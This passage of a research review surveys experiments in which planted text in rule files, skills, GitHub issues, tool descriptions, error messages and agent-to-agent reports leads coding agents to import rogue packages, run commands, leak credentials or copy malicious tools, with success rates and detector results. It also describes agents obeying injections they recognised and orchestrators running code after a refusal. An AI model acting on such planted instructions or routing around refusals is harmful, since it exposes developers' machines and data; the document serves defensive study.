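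Wang and colleagues report two success rates. The first is the share of tasks in which the agent's code imported the substitute, counting only tasks on which the agent had used the real package correctly when there was no attack. The second is the share in which the code also ran successfully and triggered the message, counting only those tasks on which the agent's code had also run when there was no attack. The substitutes existed only in the experiment, so an agent would be very unlikely to choose one by accident.

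In the main test, five open models wrote files from scratch inside the agent program OpenHands. On average, the generated code imported the substitute in 79% of tasks, and in 68% it also ran and triggered the message.

The paper describes this as more than a fivefold improvement over earlier injection methods, but the comparison is with a weak one, a hand-written attack with success rates of 15% and 11%. The strongest earlier method was TAP, an automated search that also revises its text repeatedly. Its results in the paper average about 45% and 34%, so PackHallu roughly doubled the success rate, though TAP did better in a few individual tests. Two other methods performed poorly even with access to the victim model's internals, because they produced strings of odd characters that attracted the model's attention without giving it a clear instruction.

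The researchers also tried text developed against one open model on other agents. Cursor imported the substitute in 69% to 98% of tasks, depending on the package. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 31% to 59%. In tests that changed only the model, more capable models tended to be more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models follow rule files more faithfully.

Claude Code's records cover 87 tasks involving the numerical package NumPy, and the attack succeeded in 27 of them. In 22 of those 27, the agent cited the planted rule and obeyed it, and in three it recognised the text as an injection but still complied. It refused out of suspicion in 16 tasks and silently ignored the rule in 11. In the remaining 33, it first wrote code that imported the substitute, found that the package was not installed, and went back to NumPy. The agent therefore initially went along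 with the attack in 60 tasks, and more than half of those attempts failed only because it did not install the missing package.

The attack succeeded much less often on tasks that resembled routine software maintenance. On 43 tasks that required changes across several files of an existing project, the agents imported the substitute in 19% and ran it in 16%. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the larger amount of code, which makes the planted text a smaller part of the context. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to apply the 79% figure to established projects.

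Finally, the researchers tested five programs designed to detect prompt injection. They ran the programs on 100 real rule files and a copy of each file with PackHallu text at the beginning.

| Detector | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |

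PromptArmor, which asks a language model to judge the text, missed the fewest attacks but flagged a third of the harmless files. Maloyan and Namiot's review lists error rates below 1% for it in earlier tests. Rule files are harder to screen because they normally contain instructions, so a detector can't treat instructions as a sign of attack. A rule that names a preferred package is also normal, so the detector would have to check whether that package is safe.

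## Experiments in which coding agents are led to run harmful commands

When planted text leads an agent to run a harmful command, the command runs on the developer's own machine and may finish before anyone has looked at the agent's work. The damage can therefore occur before anyone installs a package or releases a program. Researchers can measure these attacks fairly directly by logging the commands the agent runs.

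### AIShellJack

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes AIShellJack, a system for testing coding agents inside editors. In the attack it tests, a user gives the agent a task in a project to which the developer has added outside resources. The attacker can hide an instruction in one of those resources but has no direct access to the developer's computer. The attack succeeds if the agent runs unauthorised terminal commands while doing the user's task, and fails if the agent ignores or refuses the instruction.

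The researchers used rule files as the outside resource in every test. They took five from a popular public collection and paired each with an open-source project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. Two projects were in Python, and the others were a TypeScript application, a C++ program and a browser extension.

The researchers based the harmful actions on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. They took Linux scripts from Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of small scripts that act out these techniques so that companies can check whether their security software detects them. They reworded any script descriptions that openly mentioned theft or an adversary, and added standard wording that presented the action as part of the job. This produced 314 test cases covering 70 techniques in 11 categories. Most of the planted text described only an outcome, so the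 agent had to work out the commands itself.

Each test opened a new session of the editor, loaded a project with its altered rule file, and gave the agent three minutes to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) according to the rules. The researchers ran all 314 cases on all five projects using version 1.2.2 of Cursor in Auto mode, in which Cursor chooses the model. On the TypeScript project, they also tested Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in both Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They ran 2,826 tests in total, each once.

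A program then compared the commands each agent had run with the expected command. It counted an attack as successful if at least a fifth of the expected command's parts appeared, or if any matching part was more than routine set-up. Because this rule is lenient, two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand. The program had identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy, and 89.6% of the successes carried out the whole intended action. If that share holds across all the results, the highest reported success rate, 84.1%, corresponds to about 75% for complete attacks.

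### Where the 41% and 84% come from

Liu and colleagues summarise their results as a range from 41% to 84%. The two ends come from different products and projects.

| Editor and model | Project | Attack success rate, by test case |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto mode | All five projects | 66.9% to 84.1%, depending on the project |
| Cursor, Auto mode | TypeScript | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TypeScript | 76.8% in the text, 73.9% in a table |
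| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | TypeScript | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | TypeScript | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TypeScript | 41.1% |

Some reviews mistakenly attribute the two figures to different attack goals. The paper does break down its results by goal for Cursor's Auto mode across the five projects. The rates range from 55.6% for sending data out of the machine to 93.3% for gaining initial access, but those categories have only nine and three test cases. In the 56 cases of discovery, which means looking around the machine for useful information, the rate was 91.1%, perhaps because agents constantly look around in ordinary work. The rate was 68.2% for stealing credentials and 62.7% for changes that would let an attacker keep access.

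The program around the model greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out over 70% of the attacks in Cursor but only 41.1% in Copilot. In another 44.9% of the Copilot tests, it ran only ordinary development commands. The researchers did not record the agents' reasoning, so they can't tell how often an agent refused an instruction and how often it overlooked it.

### How the design affects the rates

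The researchers switched on automatic command execution in both editors and left the list of forbidden commands empty. Nobody could decline a command, so attacks succeeded more often than they would have if someone had read each approval prompt. The researchers did not repeat the main tests with approval switched on, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it may be small. In Anthropic's experiment with hired testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. If developers refused at that rate and each attack needed one approval, a success rate of 84.1% would fall only to about 73%.

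Approval prompts also don't cover every route to execution. In a further test, the planted text was an instruction to put the harmful operation into the project's source code. The resulting file contained the operation in 277 of 314 cases (88.2%). Such code can run when the developer next starts the program, without an approval prompt from the agent. The test didn't measure how many developers would have run the file without reading it.

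The altered rule file was in the project from the start, so the rates apply only once a developer has imported a poisoned file. They don't measure how often this happens, and they are far too high as estimates of a typical developer's risk. The standard request also mentioned the rule file, but this doesn't seem to have helped the attacks. In a smaller trial of 20 test cases, the standard request led to 15 successful attacks, while four other requests each led to 18 or 19.

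That trial suggests the user's wording matters little. But Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that developers affect the risk through which tasks they delegate, how they phrase them, and which skills or rules they supply. Their benchmark, CIPR, varies these choices across 1,920 instances in poisoned versions of real projects.

The editors and models date from mid-2025. Vendors have since added classifiers and sandboxes and trained newer models to resist injection, so the rates are probably too high for current products. They could also be too low, because in the PackHallu experiments more capable models were often more vulnerable to the rule files.

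Other choices lower the rates. The researchers used plain, uniform wording and tried each attack once, whereas a real attacker could revise the text after every failure. The three-minute limit also cut some attacks short.

### A harmful step that looks like part of the job

Whether the agents carried out the planted action depended heavily on how well the surrounding text justified it. In the same kind of 20-case trial, Liu and colleagues kept the action the same and varied the wording around it. Two versions with weaker framing succeeded in zero and one of the 20 cases, while two that kept stronger framing succeeded in 17 and 19.

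In their 2026 follow-up, Liu and colleagues explain that an assistant may read such text as part of the project's context and treat it as a legitimate requirement. In most projects this is correct, because genuine instructions often include installing a package, checking a setting or collecting error details before starting work. An agent may follow planted instructions even when it notices the danger. In one AIShellJack test, Cursor running Gemini 2.5 Pro described the planted step as sensitive and asked the user to review the commands, but still treated the step as part of its instructions. When commands run automatically, there may be nobody to read such a warning.

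Experiments with skills also suggest that crude attacks often fail. In *SkillJect*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected malicious skills from public sources and tested them on four agents. The agents refused or ignored most of the harmful instructions, so only a small fraction had their intended effect. Jia and colleagues suggest that some instructions were too openly harmful and others had too little to do with the skill or the task. The number of malicious skills in a public registry may therefore be higher than the number that would work.

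SkillJect automates the production of malicious skills that look more like ordinary ones. It puts the harmful operation in a helper script bundled with the skill, and writes the skill's instructions so that running the script seems like a normal part of using the skill. An agent then tries the skill on a task, and a second agent checks the log to see whether the script ran. If it didn't, the system rewrites the instructions and tries again. The attacker has to get the skill into a registry or shared project but needs no access to the victim's model or system prompt.

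Jia and colleagues tested these skills with several agent products and models, and report that the skills succeeded substantially more often than directly inserted instructions or earlier hand-written attacks. The test assumes that the victim has already installed the skill, so, like AIShellJack, it skips the hardest step for many attackers. The agent's permissions, sandbox and approval settings then determine what the script can do.

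### Bug reports

An attacker can target a coding agent by filing a bug report, without persuading a developer to import anything. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested this route with malicious GitHub issues (bug reports and requests) on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, using the models GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the attacks, 66.5% got past every safeguard in the model and the agent program.

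Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* tested 696 malicious variants of six genuine issues from two Python projects, running each variant on six combinations of agent and model. The agent carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of the 4,176 runs.

The rates varied widely with the action. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026), a post on a blog about Codex, lists them as follows:

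| Action the issue asked for | Share of runs in which the agent did it |
|---|---|
| Install a package chosen by the attacker | 96.6% |
| Change the agent's configuration to switch off safety prompts | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that would run later | 59.8% |
| Overload the machine with thousands of processes | 24.9% |

The order fits the idea that agents judge a step by whether it looks like part of the job. Fixing a bug often involves installing a package but rarely involves starting thousands of processes. The high rate for configuration changes is more surprising, since a bug fix rarely requires switching off safety prompts.

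The results also depended on the model. According to the same post, Codex Desktop carried out 84.8% of the attacks with GPT-5.3 Codex and 73.6% with GPT-5.4, while Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 carried out 41.1%. A later post on the blog, *IssueTrojanBench: When Your Issue Tracker Becomes an Attack Vector* (2026), reports that Sonnet 4.6 blocked every hidden script and every overload attempt but accepted most of the package installations and configuration changes. For Cursor with GPT-5.3 Codex, the earlier post gives a rate of 66.5% and the later one gives 84.8%. The lower figure is the average of the three models' rates, so the earlier post may have reported Cursor's overall result by mistake.

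The large number of runs makes these results look more precise than they are. The attacks succeeded 72.2% of the time in each of five locations: the issue itself, a comment on it, a source-code comment, a linked website and a PDF. Only text attached to images had a much lower success rate, 16.7%. Translating the text, moving it or changing its formatting had almost no effect. Runs that differ only in these ways are nearly repeats of one another, so the evidence comes largely from six issues and four kinds of action. Promptfoo warns against treating the results as representative of real issues or using them to rank vendors.

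Singh and colleagues found that nearly all refusals came from the models rather than the agent programs. The choice of products may partly explain this. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* points out that the tests left out Codex's command-line version, whose default sandbox would have stopped the package downloads by blocking network access.

### Tool descriptions

A malicious issue has no effect until someone assigns it to an agent, but a connected tool's description can influence the agent whatever the user asks, though it has to compete with the user's request, the system prompt and every other tool's description. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for descriptions that would make an agent run a harmful command in response to any request. It uses a language model to write a description, tries it on a simulated agent, and revises it after failures.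 The model is given the target agent's system prompt and tool definitions, which had leaked for several products.

The researchers used these leaked prompts to simulate Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, Copilot and Trae, all running Claude 4 Sonnet. They tested each agent with ten commands, pairing each command with ten user requests from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. When tuned on eight sample requests, QueryIPI succeeded in 87% of tests on average, ranging from 73% for Windsurf to 95% for Cline. A hand-written attack from earlier work succeeded in 50%.

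On the real products, QueryIPI's average fell to 50% and the hand-written attack's to 2%. Xie and colleagues attribute QueryIPI's decline to the vendors' defences and to differences between the simulations and the products. The simulated tests covered only the agent's first response, so they counted a decision to run a command before any control in the actual product could intervene. Both declines are a good reason to be cautious about any rate that comes only from simulated agents.

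With two sample requests, the attacker's simulated success rate was 70% with knowledge of the internal prompt and 20% without it. A related version of the prompt from a public collection worked as well, at 71%, so a vendor gains little by hiding the current prompt if older ones are already public. Changing the model reduced success more. When the simulated agents ran GPT-5, Grok-4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, descriptions developed against Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 26% of the time on average. For the simulated Copilot, the rate fell from 85% to almost zero.

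### Messages that arrive while the agent is working

Rule files, skills, issues and tool descriptions usually exist before the agent starts. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead tested text that a running program sends to the agent while it works. In their scenario, two teams build different parts of an application, and one team's agent is investigating a failed test that involves the other team's backend. An attacker who controls the backend puts instructions in its error messages. The agent has good reason to read these messages, because the backend is the best source of information about its own errors, but whoever runs the backend has no right to change files on the other team's computers.

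Fu and colleagues call this direct injection because the attacker's program sends the text itself, but it is indirect in the usual sense because the agent reads the text in a tool's output.

The researchers built a small to-do-list application in four programming languages and chose ten harmful actions, such as stealing a login key, installing an untrusted package and deleting the agent's history. They tested five models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-coder and Codestral-2508) in mini-swe-agent, a simple research agent, and ran each combination of model, language and action 15 times. The attack succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, 86.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest, 99.0%. The scoring was stricter than AIShellJack's. For example, a key theft counted only if the exact fake key reached the researchers' test server.

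Commercial agents resisted the attacks better than the research agent. On the Python version of the application, GPT-5.4-mini carried out 84.7% of the attacks in the research agent and 61.3% in Codex. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 98.0% in the research agent and 58.7% in Claude Code. The task, attacks and scoring were the same, so the program around the model is a reasonable explanation for each difference.

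That protection varied by action. Codex and Claude Code never changed the file permissions or added the attacker's login key, but both deleted the agent's history in every trial. When the researchers reworded the messages for the three actions that the products had resisted most, success rates rose from 0–13% to 33–73%. The original rates of about 60% are therefore not an upper limit for an attacker who can adapt.

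Fu and colleagues also tested how much the text's location matters. They put the same text in a project document, a log file and live backend feedback, and each time told the agent to inspect that source. Each rate below comes from 45 trials covering three harmful actions.

| Location of the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log file | 35.6% | 57.8% |
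| Live feedback | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Part of this difference probably comes from the wording, because the messages were written as feedback on a failed test, which made sense coming from the backend but would look out of place in a document. Text written for a rule file was much more effective in the AIShellJack tests. The difference is good evidence that agents respond to whether an instruction fits its setting, but weaker evidence that documents are a safe place for untrusted text.

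A live source can also adapt its messages to what the agent has already done. In one test, a backend that did this led three different models through all three stages of an attack in every trial. Another attack caused harm without any dangerous command by getting the agent to repeat a harmless rebuild and test 100 times. Successful attacks of this kind used an average of 12 million tokens, about 2,000 times as many as the normal task. The research agent had no step limit, and adding one would have reduced the token use.

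### Comparing the experiments

The headline rates can't be used to rank the routes by danger, because the experiments used different actions, agents and scoring rules. The results for package installation are the most comparable. In IssueTrojanBench, issues led agents to install the attacker's package in 96.6% of runs. In CARI, error messages led Codex to install an attacker's package or add it to the project in 93.3% of trials, and Claude Code in 100%. Agents probably accepted this step so readily because real projects often require it.

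AIShellJack and CARI both let agents act without a person's approval. CARI used the two products' default configurations, which Fu and colleagues say let the test commands run unapproved. The reported rates are probably too high for a developer who carefully checks every command. This setup is realistic for an agent that works unattended, but other controls still matter. CARI used fake credentials and local test servers, so a sandbox that blocks outside connections could stop a real theft even if the agent attempted it. A classifier that checks commands in the user's place could also lower the rates, though developers' own tests are a better guide to its effect than these experiments.

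## Experiments in which one model's output misdirects the next

In the experiments described so far, the agent that read the planted text also carried out the harmful action. But developers often split larger jobs among several agents. To fix the login bug, for example, one agent might read the report and summarise it, a second might edit the code, and a third might run the tests. The second and third never see the report. If planted text leads the first agent to write that a script must run before the tests will work, the others receive that claim as the first agent's own finding.

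This is the relay form of recursive injection. The attacker only has to write the bug report. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the messages between agents, because the misled agent passes the instruction on in its normal output. The recipient was a safety checker in the HackAPrompt example, but in most of the experiments below it is another agent working on the same task, often one with more powerful tools.

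### How a false report changes the next step

An orchestrator is the agent or program that decides which agent in a group acts next. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish the data that agents exchange, such as the contents of a file, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports, which the orchestrator uses to plan. The orchestrator gives an agent a task, reads its report, and chooses the next agent accordingly. If the file-reading agent reports that a file is damaged, the orchestrator may ask the coding agent to repair it. A system with a fixed plan would stop at the first unexpected error, so this flexibility is a large part of what makes agent teams useful.

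Triedman and colleagues describe an attack they call control-flow hijacking, because the attacker changes the sequence of steps that the system takes. In the basic version, a file contains text that imitates an error message and says that the file must be run before it can be read. The file-reading agent reports this as the result of its attempt to read the file. If the orchestrator accepts the report, it instructs the code-running agent to run the file, which contains the attacker's program. The file-reading agent is a confused deputy because it presents the attacker's request as its own report.

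### Tests on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT

The Cornell Tech researchers tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building agent teams. They organised AutoGen teams in three ways. Magentic-One has a central orchestrator that keeps a written record of the task, Selector has a central orchestrator without that record, and Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. They used CrewAI's default orchestrator and MetaGPT's Data Interpreter, and changed the frameworks' default settings as little as possible. The models all date from 2024.

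In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page, which led it to download a file containing a malicious program that would have given the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers altered the code-running agent to record the attempt and stop instead of running the program. They ran each combination of two wordings of the user's request and three styles of false error ten times, so each model's rate below comes from 60 trials. The last column gives the rate for three injection texts from earlier studies.

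| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Earlier injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | Not reported |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

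The paper's headline result is that malicious web pages led to code execution in 45% to 64% of trials, averaged across models. But the rates for individual models average 67% to 77% for the three AutoGen set-ups, 53% for CrewAI and 49% for MetaGPT. The paper appears to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages with those for local files, so the web attack worked more often than the headline result indicates.

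The 100% result, the highest rate in the table, comes from Round-Robin, in which no orchestrator chooses the next agent. The code-running agent gets a turn regardless of what the others report, so the false error only has to affect what that agent does on its turn. Control-flow hijacking in the strict sense therefore can't explain this result.

Attack success also depended on the method of delivery. When a single web page held both the false error and the program, average success rates against AutoGen fell to between 19% and 22%. When the page showed its text only as an image, they were between 27% and 36%. Attacks using a malicious local file almost never succeeded against MetaGPT, although the web version succeeded about nine times in ten with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

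Triedman and colleagues conclude from the near-zero rates in the last column that control-flow hijacking is a new threat, separate from indirect prompt injection. By the usual definition it is still indirect injection, but the text it uses looks like a technical problem with a stated remedy. The comparison shows how much the form of the text matters. It doesn't show that dividing the work among agents made the systems more vulnerable, because the researchers did not give the same false errors to a single agent. In the CARI experiments, a single coding agent usually obeyed instructions in error messages.

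*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, reproduces the attack in another framework, Google's Agent Development Kit. It shows that the attack isn't limited to the three original frameworks, but it gives no success rates. In one demonstration, the web-reading agent had a tool that screened web content for attacks, but the attack succeeded because the planted instruction arrived in a link the user had pasted, which the tool did not screen.

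### When individual agents refuse

Triedman and colleagues also asked the systems directly to run malicious code. GPT-4o refused in 72% of trials and never complied, and GPT-4o mini refused in 86% and complied in 6%. The two Gemini models never refused, and complied in 37% and 41%. The finding that a system can be compromised even though its agents resist harmful requests therefore applies mainly to the GPT models. With GPT-4o, for example, the web attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator, even though the model never complied with direct requests.

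In several logged runs, an agent recognised the danger but the system ran the code anyway. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a comment warning against executing it, and the code-running agent executed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code. In another, the orchestrator judged that running the file might be unsafe and practised a "safe" way of reading on a dummy file, then returned to the real file and ran it.

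A refusal stops the agent that makes it, but the orchestrator may treat it as another failed step and, if it handles failures by finding another route, do the same here. A warning helps only if it reaches the agent that decides what to run, and in the CrewAI runs with the inline warnings, it didn't. These cases are examples from the logs, and the paper gives no count of how often they occurred.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested more directly whether the sender makes a difference. They tried to get 18 models to install and run the same malware. The request came from the user, from a poisoned document in the agent's knowledge base, or from another agent that had read such a document. A user's request led 17 of the 18 models to run the malware, and a poisoned document led 15 to run it. Every model tested ran it when another agent asked.

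Most of the models behind the 100% figure also ran the malware without a second agent. Only one model resisted the user's request and three resisted the text planted in a document, so the change of sender can have changed the outcome for only a few. The figures also count models, so they don't show how often an attempt would succeed. Still, the few models that resisted the planted text ran the malware when another agent made the same request.

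A relayed message can mislead another agent without containing a harmful request. In the scheduling experiments in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), models refused direct requests to lie to other agents. But when a malicious user presented false information to an agent as true, the agent passed it on because nothing in the request looked dishonest. The paper argues that better models alone probably won't solve this, because the recipient needs to know who has the authority to make a given claim. For example, a course instructor's agent has the authority to announce a new deadline, but a student's agent does not.

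### Prompt Infection and message tags

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, had earlier tested how far planted instructions could travel through a team of agents. They built chains in which the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page and the others processed its output. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 360 pairs of user requests and attacks for three of the attacker's goals (scams, manipulated content and malware links). A fourth goal, data theft, required one agent to read the planted text, another to fetch private records, and a third to write code that sent the records out.

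The study compared two kinds of planted text. One contained an order for the first agent to pass to the second. The other, which the paper calls Prompt Infection, also made each agent repeat the whole text to the next. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, the single order rarely got past the second agent, while the self-copying text could continue down the chain. When all agents saw every message, copying mattered less. In larger teams it made data theft less successful, perhaps because each agent had to reproduce the text as well as do its part of the theft.

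GPT-4o was more dangerous than GPT-3.5 Turbo in a compromised team because it copied and followed the planted text more accurately. When attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed, it was more often because the model garbled the copy, made an error or did nothing. The paper also states that GPT-4o ignored 66% of self-copying attacks, but this seems to be a share of the failed attacks. Triedman and colleagues report that, in the same study, self-copying attacks on GPT-4o succeeded more than 80% of the time.

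Lee and Tiwari proposed a simple defence called LLM Tagging, which puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the next agent can distinguish it from user input. By itself, tagging cut the attack success rate by only 5%. This isn't surprising, since a model can still follow the instructions in a message that is labelled as coming from another agent.

Tagging worked much better in combination with other defences. Combined with marking, which inserts a special symbol into text from other agents, it stopped every attack. When it was combined with an instruction never to alter the user's request, 3% of attacks succeeded. McHugh and colleagues describe tagging as a way to stop later agents from executing untrusted instructions, but don't mention how little it achieved alone.

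Even the combined results may be optimistic. Marking alone also stopped every attack until the researchers revised the planted text to disguise the symbol, after which 76% of attacks succeeded. The researchers wrote all their attacks by hand and acknowledge that an automated search might find text that defeats tagging too.

A more recent design replaces the name tag with a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents contributed to the message. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested this design on a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time without signatures and 2.8% with them. The tests used a fixed set of attacks on older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each reported rate is the highest among three models for that type of attack.

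The paper attributes the improvement to signatures, which injected instructions can't forge. Signatures would stop an outsider from inserting a false message, but they shouldn't stop a relay by themselves, because a misled agent is still a genuine member of the team and its message carries a genuine signature. To catch a relay, the system would have to use the record of contributors to detect that outside text shaped the message, and then limit what the message can cause.

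### Agent teams in 2026

The effect persists in tests from 2026, but its size depends heavily on the model and the team of agents. None of the tests below repeats the Cornell experiment on newer models. The closest is *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026), which compares single agents with CrewAI teams on the same tasks, tools and attacks.

In one attack, the user asks the system to buy a product and, if anything goes wrong, to look for a fix online and apply it. The checkout page returns an error. One agent finds a planted forum post with a false remedy and passes the steps to a second agent, which saves the user's session data to a file and uploads it to the attacker's site. Session data can let someone else act as the logged-in user. The second agent never sees the post. By the time it uploads the file, it no longer has the information that the file is sensitive, even though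 it created the file.

Another attack uses a fake login page to steal a stored password. In the team version, one agent comes across the page and asks a second agent, which holds the passwords, to log in. Each rate below comes from 36 trials.

| Model | Session data, single agent | Session data, team | Password, single agent | Password, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
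| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% | 11% | 69% |

Working alone, Sonnet 4.6 almost always protected the session data and GPT-5.4 usually protected the password, but in a team each failed at the same task in most trials. On session data, GPT-5.4's results alone and in a team differed by only three trials. GPT-5.2 did better in a team, though apparently by accident. Malla and Siby read the logs of failed session-data attacks on the two GPT models' teams and found that in 22 of 26 cases an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed. This mistake would also stop legitimate work.

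Security warnings in the agents' instructions helped single agents more than teams. With the warnings, the session-data attack always failed against three of the four models working alone, but against only one team. Single agents with warnings often avoided the malicious post, while teams still visited it. The user's request to apply fixes found online made this attack easier, and the attack leaked data rather than executing code.

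Adding agents can also make a system safer if some of them check the others' work. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (2025) found that a team of coder, reviewer and tester agents resisted code injection better than a coder alone or a coder and tester. The three-agent team was less efficient at writing code. Adding a security analysis agent recovered some of the lost efficiency and further lowered the attack success rate, but several types of attack still worked.

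Agents' roles can affect whether an attack succeeds as much as which agents communicate with each other. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the connections between agents the same and changed only the role descriptions. The same attack succeeded almost every time with one set of roles and rarely with another. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and a small open model, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. But the result is a reason not to treat the Cornell rates as fixed properties of AutoGen or CrewAI, since developers normally write their own roles.

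*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in this section, using a benchmark called TrustFork. The researchers ran eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in three agent programs (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi). Each orchestrator could consult four helper agents, one of which the researchers had given a risky goal. The benchmark therefore tests only whether the orchestrator acts on a bad report, not how an injection could compromise a helper in the first place.

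When another helper contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and program. The rate was 49% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode and 92% for Kimi K3. The paper counts only 760 runs, out of 27,826, in which the orchestrator followed the risky helper despite a contradiction, so some of the individual rates may rest on few runs. When the orchestrator had to consult all four helpers, a safer response was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%.

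The orchestrators also relied on labels that an attacker could fake. The benchmark sometimes told the orchestrator which helpers belonged to its own model family. Swapping those labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky helper's response. In one run, the orchestrator let a helper falsely labelled as a member of its family run a poisoned clean-up tool, and the helper deleted every cache directory before another helper checked the tool. A name tag like Lee and Tiwari's can therefore give an orchestrator reason to trust a message as well as to doubt it. Of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the helpers' identities worked most consistently.

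## Experiments in which injected text is stored and copied

A relayed instruction usually lasts only as long as the agents' shared task. An injection can last much longer if the agent saves something it will load again, such as a false note about how to run the project's tests. Deleting the malicious bug report doesn't remove the note.

For an injection to persist across sessions, the agent must save the attacker's text or something derived from it, a later session must load that saved text, and the model must act on it again. Whether a session loads the text depends on where the agent saved it. A coding agent loads its rule file every session. A memory that keeps only the most recent text eventually drops old entries, while a searchable memory returns an entry only when it seems relevant to the task. *Zombie Agents* (2026), which studies attacks on agents' memories, concludes that persistence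 depends heavily on how the memory is designed.

Saving the text can also fail. *SkillJack* (2026) showed that a poisoned record of a past task can become a lasting skill in two systems that learn skills from experience. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) retried the attack on two other systems in *SkillPoison*, and it fully succeeded in three of nine attempts on one and none of nine on the other. Across this attack and a similar one, the systems rejected 24 of 36 attempts as unsafe and kept only part of the intended behaviour in another nine. SkillPoison's own attack has a reported success rate of about 96%, but it assumes that the attacker can choose which past tasks the agent learns from, which few outsiders could do.

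### Agents that copy the tools they read

Some agents write a small tool for each task, save it, and look through their saved tools before writing the next one. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, introduced this approach, and researchers have since applied it to software engineering. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an attacker adds malicious tools to such an agent's library. The paper uses "skills" to mean these executable tools, not the written instructions that Claude Code loads as skills.

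In EVOMAL, the agent only reads the attacker's skill as an example while writing its own tool, whereas in most attacks on skill libraries it runs the attacker's skill. Models tend to imitate the examples in their context, so the new tool may contain the same malicious code under a name the agent chose. The agent then runs and saves the tool, and can retrieve it as another example in later tasks. Wu and colleagues call this self-poisoning.

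The researchers built a library of 232 ordinary skills and eight malicious ones. They used a keyword filter to select 153 tasks involving software tools from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real GitHub issues. For each task, a search returned the five skills with the closest descriptions. The agent could read their code but not call them, so every infection came from copying. The researchers asked the agent to write a reusable tool for each issue, which probably encouraged more copying than a plain request to fix the bug. The malicious code tried to send fake credentials to a test server on the same machine.

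The experiment covered six models, none of them among the strongest closed models. Depending on the model, the agent saved a newly infected tool in 31 to 64 of the 153 tasks (20.3% to 41.8%). The search returned at least one malicious skill in 120 tasks for every model, so the models differed only in how often they copied what it returned. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 53% of those 120 tasks and GPT-OSS-120B in 26%. The copies usually worked, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the malicious code reached the test server in 62 of the 64 tasks where the agent saved an infected tool.

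Wu and colleagues also report that the libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the attacker had planted. These multiples are calculated from the same results, by adding the eight originals to the 31 to 64 copies and dividing by eight. More tasks would have produced a larger multiple. The agents worked from a fixed library in this test, so they copied the original skills and not one another's copies.

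### How much depends on the inducement

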